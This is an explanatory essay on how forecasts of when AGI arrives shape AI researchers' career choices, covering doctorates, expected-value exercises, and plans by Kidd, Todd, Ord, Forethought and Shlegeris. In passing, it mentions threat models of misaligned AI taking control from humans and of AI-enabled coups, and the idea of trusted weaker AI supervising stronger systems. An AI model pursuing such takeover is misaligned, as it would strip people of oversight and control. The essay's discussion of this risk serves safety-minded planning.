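# How expectations of near-term AGI shape the career decisions of AI researchers

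## What it means for a career choice to depend on when AGI arrives

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Many of those who build today's AI systems expect it within a few years, and some AI researchers and aspiring researchers plan their careers around that expectation. They skip or leave doctoral programmes, look for work only at a few leading companies, move into AI safety or government policy while they think they still have time, or turn down long projects that AI might finish first. Whether such a choice makes sense depends partly on the forecast and partly on how the person thinks AGI will affect their job, influence or life. People who cite the same date often expect quite different effects.

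### Timelines and the length of a research training

In AI, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when AGI, or some other named level of AI, arrives. Someone who says "AGI in 2030" usually means that 2030 is near the middle of a wide distribution. Short timelines put substantial probability on arrival within about five years. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, described three scenarios in a May 2026 interview. If people at the leading AI companies are right, AGI arrives perhaps between 2028 and 2030. If they have overlooked bottlenecks, such as slower growth in computing power, AI that can do AI research is delayed until the early 2030s. If current methods reach their limits, progress could plateau for several decades.

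Those leading companies are the frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. One of their aims is automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do the work of AI researchers with little or no human help. Todd watches that milestone because each improvement in AI could then make the research itself faster. He estimates that each company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers on existing chips, roughly a thousandfold increase in the research workforce. Progress would speed up by less than that because chips for experiments would still be scarce. Todd cites an estimate from the research group Forethought that five years of progress in one year is quite plausible.

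Training as a researcher can take more than a decade. An American bachelor's degree takes four years, and a doctorate in computer science typically takes another five or six. European doctorates tend to take three or four. People who stay in academia often add a postdoc, a temporary research post of one to three years. A student who began an American doctorate in September 2026 will probably finish in 2031 or 2032. One who began a bachelor's degree that month and goes on to a doctorate and a two-year postdoc will be looking for a first permanent research job in 2037 or 2038.

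### What three insiders forecast

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most fully argued of the prominent 2026 forecasts in issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026). He gave about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor with no humans involved, and a 30% chance for 2027.

Clark thinks AI research is mostly patient engineering. Researchers take a system that works, enlarge it, see what breaks, repair it and enlarge it again. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, are rare. AI already does much of the engineering. On SWE-Bench, a test built from real software issues, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in spring 2026. The research organisation METR measures the length of task that AI can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled human would take.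 That length grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. Clark therefore argues that a model without much originality could still advance the field, though more slowly than a creative one.

Some of the evidence in his essay suggested that AI research would not be automated so soon. On a test of fine-tuning, the further training that fits a model to particular tasks, the best AI systems scored 25% to 28% that spring, against 51% for models that human researchers had tuned. Clark also gave 2027 a lower probability because he had not yet seen AI produce, in any major way, the unconventional insights that he thinks research sometimes needs. He leaves a 40% chance that AI research will not be automated by the end of 2028. If it isn't, he expects that current methods have a fundamental deficiency that only human invention can fix. Well-trained human researchers would then be valuable.

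Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the broadcaster Hannah Fry that there is a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, to follow three to six years later.

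Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told The Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and he has proposed a demanding test for it, described in Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

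Hassabis's predicted date for AGI has moved closer. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), reports that his forecast went from "very likely within five years" in April to three to five years in June and two to three in October. Kanchwala notes that other outlets give different earlier figures, some of them longer, and calls the exact path disputed. Between June and October, the latest date in his range moved from mid-2031 to late 2029. A student considering a five-year doctorate in June could have expected to graduate at about the time AGI arrived, but under the October forecast would graduate two years after it.

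The three forecasts appear to agree partly because of how they are worded. Legg's full AGI is closest to what Hassabis means by AGI, but the dates Legg gave Fry put it around 2031 to 2034, well after Hassabis's window ends. Clark's event need not be AGI by either man's definition, since a model could train its successor and still do much office work badly. Minimal AGI could arrive without threatening any research scientist's job, because most people can't do that job either.

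A career plan that depends on the arrival of AGI is hard to follow if it doesn't define AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as proof that AGI is now a marketing term. That may be too harsh, but the announcement would have given little guidance to a student who had resolved to drop everything once AGI arrived.

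Insiders also stand to gain money and prestige from fast progress, which is a reason to discount their forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored various groups' forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Events the leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen. Multiplying Hassabis's two to three years by the same factor of one to three puts AGI between 2028 and 2035. This is only an illustration, because a rule drawn from 18 months of forecasts may not hold for a date years away. But the range starts well before a new doctoral student would graduate and ends well after, so even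 a reader who mostly trusts insider forecasts can't say whether AGI or graduation will come first.

### One date, three expectations

A researcher who accepts one of these dates can draw conclusions about her career only if she also has a belief about what will happen then. People commonly treat three such beliefs as one.

The simplest reason is that AI will soon do the researcher's job. This lowers the value of skills that AI is about to acquire and of results that it could soon produce cheaply, so she has a reason to prefer work that pays off early and skills that AI complements. It gives her no particular reason to work on AI safety, and she might sensibly leave AI research altogether. Partial automation doesn't always hurt workers, either. In a summary of the May interview, host Zershaaneh Qureshi describes Todd's example of radiologists. AI reads medical images well, but radiologists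 spend only about a third of their time on images, and their employment has risen, with American pay at around $500,000 a year. A researcher whose coding AI takes over may likewise become more valuable for a while, because she can run more experiments and somebody still has to choose them. On this view, automation starts to hurt her when AI can do the remaining tasks as well.

A different belief is that her chance to influence the outcome will soon end. Hassabis has spoken of a "precious window before AGI arrives", a phrase TechRadar used in the headline of *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. The reasoning is that once the feedback loop of automated AI research starts, AI systems will do most of the research, and one company might command a workforce larger than the whole human one. Decisions made just before that point would then matter a great deal, and someone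 who arrived afterwards would have little left to decide. If that is right, she should quickly join the people making those decisions or doing the safety work, even if her credentials suffer somewhat.

The argument concerns whether a person's work can still affect the outcome, not whether her job is secure. A civil servant whose post is never taken by AI could still find one day that the post no longer matters. The argument applies only to people who want to affect the outcome and are in a position to. Todd guesses that someone with ten years in government may be able to help 10 or 100 times more than a new graduate, so anyone using a forecast date has to weigh it against how fast their own ability to help is growing.

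A researcher may also fear that she won't live to use her career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that raise what she can achieve later. Clark, in *Import AI 410*, wrote that many people who care about AI go into policy for "fundamentally eschatological reasons", because they literally believe that badly managed AI could end the world. A professorship at 45 or a pension is much less attractive to someone who believes this. A milder fear is that everyone survives, but the world changes so much that a doctorate is no longer useful. Todd acknowledges that even many of the good outcomes could leave the world "totally alien to us".

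By itself, this fear gives her reason only to discount deferred rewards and do what is worth doing now. For someone who loves the daily work of a doctorate, that could mean staying in one, whether or not she expects to finish it. The fear gives her reason to choose safety work only if she also believes that her own effort would make the catastrophe less likely.

These differences can affect a single decision, such as that of a doctoral student in machine learning who has two years left and an offer from an AI safety group. If she mainly expects AI to do her job, she should ask whether her thesis results and skills will still be scarce in 2028. The answer might lead her to change topic or take the best-paid job available, but it gives her no particular reason to join the safety group. If she mainly expects to lose her chance of influence, she should take the offer, provided that she would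 do something useful there within the two years. If she expects never to use the degree, she can ignore its future value and compare what her life would be like next month under each option.

These expectations also rest on different forecasts. Clark's event is the one that would threaten an AI researcher's job, start the feedback loop and so close the window. Ordinary office workers have more to fear from Legg's minimal AGI. The fear of not living to use one's training does not follow from any of the three dates alone, because it also depends on an assumption about how dangerous the technology is.

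### The counterfactual test

A career choice is timeline-driven if the person would have chosen differently had they expected AGI to arrive decades later, for example in 2060.

The question varies only her belief about when AGI will arrive and holds everything else fixed, including other people's timelines. Frontier labs may be able to pay what they do partly because investors expect AGI soon, and if everybody expected AGI in 2060, the lab might never have made her an offer. The question therefore assumes that she still has the offer.

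A hypothetical student leaves her doctorate in the third year for a very large salary at a frontier lab and says that AGI is near. If she would have left for that salary whatever her forecast, timelines did not drive her choice. If, expecting AGI in 2060, she would have finished her thesis and joined the lab two years later, her forecast explains why she left early but not why she chose the lab. Money and timelines can also work together. If she believes that wages for human researchers will collapse after AGI, a high salary now is worth more to her than it would be with forty good earning years ahead, so a choice that looks purely financial still depends on when she expects AGI.

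A second student leaves because his experiments need thousands of specialised chips and his university department owns a few dozen. If he expected AGI in 2060, he would still lack chips and would still leave, unless he would then have waited for a promised national computing centre. In that case, impatience about AGI did play a part in his decision. Both students leave in the same year, for the same kind of employer, with a thesis unfinished, so someone who only counts departures cannot distinguish the two cases.

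People tend to forget that a decision to stay can also depend on when someone expects AGI. Suppose a student had meant to leave for a start-up but now thinks AGI is close. Her thesis is about how humans can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and changing jobs would take six months that she doesn't believe she can spare. If she had expected AGI in 2060, she would have left. Her choice depends on her timeline as much as a resignation could, but it won't appear in records of who quit.

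The 2060 test has a known limitation when two causes are each enough to produce a choice, because removing either one changes nothing. A student who would have left for the salary alone, and would also have left for AGI alone, fails the test. She would also fail a matching test for salary, so it can seem that she left for no reason. That result is acceptable here because the test is meant to identify people whose plans would change if their forecast changed, and hers would not.

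### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

The obvious way to apply the test is to ask people, but their answers deserve less trust than they usually get, partly because people can have several reasons for the same choice. A researcher who expects AGI, has a good job offer and finds her thesis dull may not know which of these she could have lacked and still made the same choice. Pay is the rival cause that most often accompanies an expectation of AGI.

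People may also misremember why they made a choice. Someone who abandoned a struggling thesis in 2024 can read AGI forecasts in 2026 and recall having expected the same thing when they left. Leaving because AGI was near is a better story than leaving because the thesis wasn't working, and after telling it a few times, they may believe it.

The reasons people give for a career choice can also depend on their audience. Among colleagues at a frontier lab or a safety organisation, concern about AGI is a respectable motive, while money is a slightly embarrassing one. With a thesis supervisor or a worried parent, the reverse may be true, and the same person may talk about salary and not mention AGI. Stated reasons can therefore overcount timeline-driven choices in one setting and undercount them in another, so no single correction will fix both errors.

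Better evidence exists, though none of it is conclusive. A forecast written down before the decision is more reliable than one recalled later, and a choice is stronger evidence if the person gave up money to make it. Changes in forecasts also help, since someone who plans around Hassabis's dates should have reconsidered something when those dates moved between June and October 2026. Someone who expects AGI by 2029 might also save differently for retirement, although people can hold a forecast without applying it to their savings.

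Todd's own career illustrates how a choice can depend on timelines. In 2015 or 2016, OpenAI had just started, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was recent, and AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. Todd saw then that it was a good time to work on AI. He kept building effective altruism, the movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, because the work suited his skills and AI was still so uncertain. As timelines shortened, he moved to working on AI directly, and he told 80,000 Hours in an interview about his new book on careers that he almost wished he had moved sooner. The same person chose differently when his beliefs about the date changed, and ordinary life seldom offers a closer approximation to a counterfactual. But he was looking back over ten years in which AI safety had also become a field with far more jobs, so his change in timelines may not fully explain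 the move.

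## How a forecast date should enter a career plan

A forecast of when AGI will arrive spreads probability over many years, but a student can usually start only one job or degree at a time. To choose one, she also has to estimate how much she could achieve with each option if AGI came early, late or somewhere in between. Most people who have written about this want to reduce the risks from AI, so they measure achievement by how much it reduces those risks. Someone who cared mainly about earnings could use the same method.

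### Kidd's exercise

In early 2023, Ryan Kidd, who helped run the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, proposed a simple method in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*. He had seen many people enter AI safety, come to believe that AGI was near and catastrophe likely, and drop everything for research that might be useful within a few years. He thought many of them lacked the skills to make much difference that soon. He sometimes gave them an exercise instead of telling them what to do.

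They write down their credences, or degrees of belief, that AGI will arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042. For each date they write the plan they would follow if they were certain of it, and estimate how far that plan would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe. They then multiply each plan's impact by their credence in its date and work towards the plan with the largest product. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for whichever option makes a quantity largest.)

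The exercise separates the most likely date for AGI from the date most worth preparing for. A student may think AGI is most likely to arrive in 2027 but still do better to prepare for 2032, because by 2027 she would barely have learned to run an experiment. Kidd also warns people not to adjust the probabilities they assign to justify a plan they already prefer. He wrote the post in half an hour, after a few hours' thought, and offers the model only as worth considering.

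Suppose the student can take a research job at a safety organisation now or do a doctorate first. Her credences and the impact of each option might look like this:

| AGI arrives in | Credence | Impact of job now | Impact of doctorate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2032 | 0.35 | 2 | 3 |
| 2042 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

The impact numbers are invented and their unit is arbitrary. They represent a person who would become a much better researcher by doing a doctorate but would still be near the start of it in 2028.

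Her best plan for 2028 is the job, with a product of 0.40 × 3 = 1.20. Her best plan for both 2032 and 2042 is the doctorate, with products of 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 and 0.25 × 4 = 1.00. The job has the largest product, so by Kidd's method she should take it.

On her own figures, that is a mistake. If she takes the job and AGI arrives in 2032, she will still have done some good, and Kidd's shortcut leaves this out. It also never adds together the two products that belong to the doctorate. The expected impact of a plan is the sum, over every date, of her credence in the date times the plan's impact if AGI arrives then:

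- Job now: (0.40 × 3) + (0.35 × 2) + (0.25 × 1) = 2.15
- Doctorate first: (0.40 × 0.5) + (0.35 × 3) + (0.25 × 4) = 2.25

The doctorate comes out slightly ahead. Another problem with the shortcut is that its answer, unlike the full sum, depends on how she groups the dates. If she merged 2032 and 2042 into a single "later" date with a credence of 0.60, the doctorate's product would be 2.05 and the shortcut would favour it, even though her beliefs hadn't changed.

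Kidd suggests that people who dislike risk choose a plan with some payoff at all three dates, or combine elements of their three plans, which brings the exercise closer to adding up a plan's payoffs across all possible dates. But even someone who doesn't mind risk should add up those payoffs.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

If the student's credences were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the job would score 2.30 and the doctorate 1.95, so a modest shift towards earlier dates would reverse the decision. The two options tie when her credence in 2028 is about 42%, if the ratio between her credences in 2032 and 2042 stays the same. She started at 40%, and hardly anyone can judge the odds of AGI precisely enough to distinguish the two.

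The impact numbers matter just as much. With the original credences, cutting the doctorate's value in 2042 from 4 to 3.5 puts the job ahead. Given what this student believes now, the options are too close for the arithmetic to settle her choice, so she could decide on other grounds, such as how good the supervisor is or how much she would enjoy the work.

For another student, the forecast may not matter to this choice. Suppose he has no research experience, so the job's values are only 0.5, 1 and 1, while the doctorate's are the same as before. The doctorate is then at least as good as the job at every date, so no credences could make the job the better choice.

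People can easily misjudge their own impact. One reader of Kidd's post replied that aspiring researchers tend to overestimate the experience they need. He or she noted that a few people had made useful contributions within their first year, though they generally had a background in machine learning. Several respected senior researchers had only a few years' experience. Another reader often heard people say they were doing a doctorate because they could achieve nothing if AGI came soon. He thought they had overlooked work outside research, such as governance and outreach. Either correction would raise the job's estimated value in 2028.

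The growth of the field also matters, because one more researcher adds more to a field of 300 people than to a field of 1,500. A student who imagines her skills in 2042 but assumes the safety field will still be its current size will put too high a number in the bottom row. On the other hand, if everyone with short timelines skipped training, the field might lack experienced researchers, which would make a doctorate more valuable. Kidd asks people to consider what would happen if everyone used his method.

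### Credences that change within months

Probability estimates are no steadier than the impact estimates, even among people who forecast AI for a living. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised his probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little below 30%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in April 2026, he called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

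The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its view in less than three months. In mid-August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, then gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that it would probably arrive during 2027. The main cause of the change was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

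The student with the table doesn't need to reconsider her career after each of these announcements, because a new forecast gives her reason to switch only if it moves her probability across her tipping point of 42%. If she treats these milestones as AGI and borrows Greenblatt's probability for her 2028 row, she is below 42% both before and after his change, so she does the doctorate. If she borrows Kokotajlo's, she was already above it in August and should take the job. The November update should make her surer of that choice but not change it. She should worry more that two well-informed forecasters put her on opposite sides of the tipping point.

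One of Kidd's readers suggested allowing for future changes, because people's timelines had kept getting shorter. Kidd's own advice was to expect plans to change, but not in a predictable direction, since anyone who can predict a change should make it now. Timelines have not always shortened, however. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, had prepared a video on why many experts' timelines had lengthened since the year before. He recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that opinion had already swung back by the time he published it.

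The recent forecasting record gives some reason to put more weight on early dates. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. A student therefore has more reason to move her dates earlier if she is worried about AI that does research than about AI that transforms the whole economy.

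### Why the median is a poor date to plan for

Many people avoid this arithmetic by planning as if AGI will arrive at the middle of their probability distribution. The philosopher Toby Ord argued against this in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, using Kokotajlo's forecast at the time as his main example. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considered 2028 the likeliest single year but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

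Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms. It gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Someone who planned for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. She would be unprepared if AGI came sooner and would gain nothing from the extra years if it came later.

Ord's own forecast is for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its makers did not intend. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. In a later conversation with Wiblin, he said he couldn't rule out such AI arriving within nine months.

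Slow projects look better to someone who considers a wide distribution of dates than to someone who thinks of only one. Ord had assumed that he had no time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to be planned, written, published and read widely enough to matter. But he gives only a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. If the book is worthless in that case and unaffected otherwise, it keeps 80% of the value he would have given it if he had ignored AI. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after this adjustment.

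The 80% figure depends on Ord's forecast, so it doesn't apply to people with different forecasts. Kokotajlo's median in March was four years away, so on his distribution the same book would have kept less than half its value. Ord also says that later work may be worth less even if it arrives in time, because AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of arriving too late.

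### Rising ability and falling leverage

Benjamin Todd set out short, medium and long scenarios, then compared two opposing arguments about which one people should plan for.

One argument is that people should act as if the shortest scenario were true. The world would be least prepared for it and few people would be working on the problem, so each person's effort would do more good. The opposing argument is that most people will be more capable later. Someone who has just started college may not have graduated by 2029. Todd told 80,000 Hours that a person's ability to help is "curving up" while the leverage of their effort goes down, and that the best year to aim for is when the two cross.

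Ability and leverage can't literally cross, because they have different units. The idea can be made precise by defining a person's impact, if AGI arrives in a given year, as her ability by then multiplied by the leverage available. Aiming for a later year is better as long as her ability grows more than enough to offset the fall in leverage. The best year is the one where further growth in ability would only just offset the fall.

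Suppose leverage falls by 20% for each year that AGI arrives later. A person's ability then has to rise by 25% a year to keep her impact constant. A student might improve by 60% in her first year, then by 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. Her impact would grow for four years and shrink in the fifth, so she should plan for AGI arriving in four years. A senior official whose influence grows by 5% a year would lose impact from the first year, so she should plan for the earliest date on which she can do anything useful. These rates are invented too, but they show why Todd would advise the two differently even if they agreed about when AGI will arrive. Even if the official can do twenty times as much as the student at the start, her target year depends only on how fast her ability is still growing.

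Todd draws the same practical conclusion. He thinks younger people should generally lean towards the medium scenario, while established people, who have less career capital left to gain, can concentrate on the short one. Averaging the two arguments, he suggests planning for something a little longer than the shortest scenario. He doesn't think most people should act as if nothing beyond three years matters, though he sees a case for much more urgency than there was ten years ago.

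A single target year has the same weakness as Kidd's shortcut, because it leaves out what the plan would achieve at every other date. It also omits probability, which Todd calls the biggest factor. His model is most useful for filling in the table. The student can estimate how good she would be by 2028, 2032 and 2042 under each option, reduce the later figures for falling leverage, then weight the results by her credences and add them up.

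### Whether short timelines really offer more leverage

Todd assumes in his model that leverage falls as timelines lengthen. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines that assumption for three cases, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It sets aside how likely each case is.

Effort may count for more on short timelines, for two familiar reasons. Fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, and the risk that AI systems take control from humans is probably higher. Progress after automation would probably be faster if automation began in 2027 than if it began later, leaving less time for institutions to react or for researchers to use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones.

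Longer timelines also have advantages. Money, organisations and trained researchers can multiply, and people may better understand what needs doing. But governments and philanthropists will have noticed the problem by then, so any one person will have less risk left to remove.

Forethought argues that preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future that follows is good. Someone who reduces the risk of takeover by one percentage point has achieved less if a handful of people then seize power. Forethought therefore multiplies a person's reduction in takeover risk by the expected value of the future without a takeover.

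To estimate that value, two contributors, Mia and Will, each estimated the probability of clearing four hurdles. The world would have to prevent a group of fewer than 20 people from controlling nearly all its resources, and avoid other catastrophes such as engineered pandemics. People with good enough values would have to hold power, and they would have to avoid locking in mistakes or failing to cooperate. Multiplying the probabilities gave Mia scores of 0.21 if AGI arrives in 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. Will's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Will expects a much worse future than Mia does, but both score a 2035 arrival higher than a 2027 one, by 29% for Mia and 54% for Will. Forethought rounds this to 30–50%.

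The danger of extreme concentration of power lowers the score most on short timelines, while the greater chance that China or another authoritarian country leads in AI lowers it most on long ones. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good.

Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start useful work immediately may well be right to focus on short timelines. It advises funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035. If AGI comes by 2027, capable people will probably be in short supply, and funders will struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in the time left. With more years, they can build organisations and may eventually be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers under human control. Forethought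 tentatively advises people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing AI-enabled coups, to focus on timelines of ten years or more, because their work only matters if humanity first avoids an AI takeover.

None of this advice is aimed directly at students choosing a degree. The 30–50% difference is small compared with the tenfold or hundredfold gain in ability that Todd thinks someone might get from ten years in government. For most people at the start of a career, how fast they are improving should count for much more than Forethought's adjustment.

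The adjustment can still matter when the options are close, as they are in the student's table. Suppose her impact numbers measure only reductions in takeover risk, and she scales the 2032 and 2042 rows by Forethought's scores for 2035 and 2045 relative to 2027. The job then wins by 2.27 to 2.22 with Mia's scores, but the doctorate wins by 2.80 to 2.53 with Will's. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, although the published table gives 0.14. If the student uses the higher figure, the doctorate moves slightly ahead with Mia's scores too.

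These differences are too small to base a career choice on. Forethought calls the work a "rough research note" and warns that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily have ranked short timelines first. It considers the numbers less important than the general point that the calculation should include the value of the future after a successful intervention.

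### Choices that can be undone

In practice the student can often change course when she learns more, although the discussion so far has assumed that she chooses only once. Being able to change course can matter more than any of the refinements above. One of Kidd's readers proposed following a strategy suited to the near term, then revising it if AGI has not arrived by a set date.

Suppose she takes the job now and starts a doctorate in 2029 if AGI still hasn't arrived. If it arrives in 2028, she has lost nothing and scores 3. If it arrives in 2032, it interrupts her studies, and she might score 1.5. If it arrives in 2042, she will have finished her doctorate a few years late and might score 3.5. Weighted by her original credences, these scores total 2.60, more than either the job alone (2.15) or the doctorate now (2.25).

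This depends on a university still offering her a place in 2029. If none does, she stays in the job and the figure is back to 2.15. With these invented numbers, taking the job first is better if her chance of getting a place later is above about 22%. A strong applicant could fairly easily exceed that, but a student who turned down a rare offer from the only suitable supervisor might not.

There is a general reason to prepare for early dates before late ones. A researcher who prepares for AGI in 2028 will still have time to do something else if it doesn't come by then. If she prepares for 2042 and it comes in 2028, she may find out too late to change. Todd similarly says that people who bet wrongly on the short scenario probably won't have "burned too many bridges", though he adds that this depends on what they are doing. Forethought points out that some work for long timelines can't wait.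 A research community that takes ten years to build will still take about ten years if people start it in 2029.

How someone leaves can matter as much as whether she leaves. A doctoral student who takes an approved leave of absence generally keeps her place for a limited period and can return if the job goes badly or her forecast changes. If she withdraws, she may have to apply again, with no guarantee of the same supervisor or funding. She can start the new job just as soon by taking leave, so if her university offers it on reasonable terms, a forecast gives her little reason to withdraw. But a one-year leave will probably end before anyone knows whether AGI is coming in 2028, and she will then have to decide whether to return with only somewhat better information.

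Savings and reputation are harder to recover. Someone who spends her savings because she expects AGI by 2028 will have fewer choices in 2029 if it hasn't arrived. Ord advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AGI came late. A researcher who tells every colleague that the world will be unrecognisable by 2028 may have trouble getting them to listen in 2030 if she was wrong.

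Being able to change course helps the student little if she learns nothing along the way. Another of Kidd's readers observed that someone who plans as though certain of a date has no reason to gather evidence about the date or her own abilities. A short research placement might show the student whether the job is worth 3 to her or closer to 1, and that uncertainty may be easier to reduce than her uncertainty about AGI. In SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), Todd recommends what he calls an ABZ plan for decisions under deep uncertainty, with a preferred option (plan A), a nearby alternative (plan B), and a fallback if both fail (plan Z).

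After the AI Futures Project's November update, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he argued that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, and also bad if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback if things take longer. He was writing about plans for handling superintelligence, and few careers could pass both tests. A new undergraduate can't be ready for 2027, but she can at least pass the second test by making sure that she will still have money, references and something to do in 2030.

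### A plan from 2023

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research published his plan in April 2023 in *A freshman year during the AI midgame*. He decided to act as if he had four years, until April 2027, before progress towards AGI should substantially change what he did with his time, and three more, until April 2030, before AI transformed the world unrecognisably.

He called the first period the midgame, when interest in AI would be mainstream but companies would not yet expect the systems they were building to transform the world. In the endgame, companies would believe they were about to build such systems, with a real risk of takeover. Four years was shorter than his median estimate for the midgame, and three years was about what he expected for the endgame.

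During the midgame, he could work at an organisation that had little to do with the AI companies and look for new alignment techniques, which are ways of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In the endgame, it might be too late for new ideas to mature, and he would probably want to work at or closely with an AI company. He planned to put about 70% of his effort into succeeding in the midgame, about 20% into learning things with no immediate benefit, and a little into preparing for the endgame.

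He modeled the pace on the first year of a four-year American degree. Each month is about 2% of the degree, which is too much to waste but doesn't justify constant sprinting. He had felt rushed and exhausted for much of the previous year, and guessed that this had made him less productive.

Someone at Redwood reviewed the plan in a later comment, around when the third year of the imaginary degree would have begun. By then Redwood was doing less speculative research and concentrating on making straightforward safety methods work. It also had much more contact with AI companies, mostly by advising on policy and pitching research. Some of the changes Shlegeris had associated with the endgame had therefore begun about two years early. The reviewer's median forecast was now that AI would be clearly transformative, or nearly so, in about four years. The reviewer was also less sure that newcomers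 should think of themselves as first-year students, but the advice about not feeling rushed still seemed relevant.

As of December 2026, four months of the four years remain, and four years looks like a good guess. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace human researchers in 2027. More than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement, listed by Wiblin, calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development. The endgame, as Shlegeris describes it, may already have started.

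The plan could be useful even if he did not follow it exactly. He was still at Redwood in early 2026, when Shlegeris and Greenblatt discussed the organisation's history in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. In his post, he had left open whether he would join a company and described what kind of work would stop making sense as the endgame approached. That gave him something to watch for besides the date, so he could adjust when conditions changed, whether or not that was in April 2027.

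We can't tell whether he achieved more this way than he would have by joining a company in 2023. He was also already an established researcher, so he could do useful work from the start of his four years, whereas someone beginning a degree that spring would have spent most of them learning the basics. But planning for a date earlier than his median seems to have served him well. If he had planned for the median, he would now be expecting more of the midgame than he is likely to get.

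## Skipping, leaving or finishing a PhD

Shlegeris could put his four years straight into research because he already knew how to do it. Most people learn during a doctorate, which takes about as long as many forecasters give AGI. The argument against starting one has four premises:

1. AGI may well arrive before a new student graduates, or soon after.
2. The skills and the credential pay off mainly after graduation.
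3. A capable person can learn the same skills faster elsewhere.
4. University groups lack the models and computing power for the research that matters.

The argument against doing a PhD depends on timelines only in its claim that AGI may arrive before the degree has made up for the years it took. Most education brings its benefits late, and people accept that unless they think something will cut those benefits short. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could still believe that companies teach research faster and have better equipment, and either belief might be enough to put her off a doctorate.

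### What the delay costs

Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team and has a doctorate in AI himself, makes that claim most bluntly. *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste* (Fore, 2026) reports that he thinks there will be nothing left to do in AI by the time a new student finishes, and that even applying AI to robots will be a solved problem. He suggests a niche such as AI for biology, or perhaps no degree at all. But a doctorate in AI for biology takes just as long, so suggesting one makes sense only if the problems in that field are solved much later than those in robotics.

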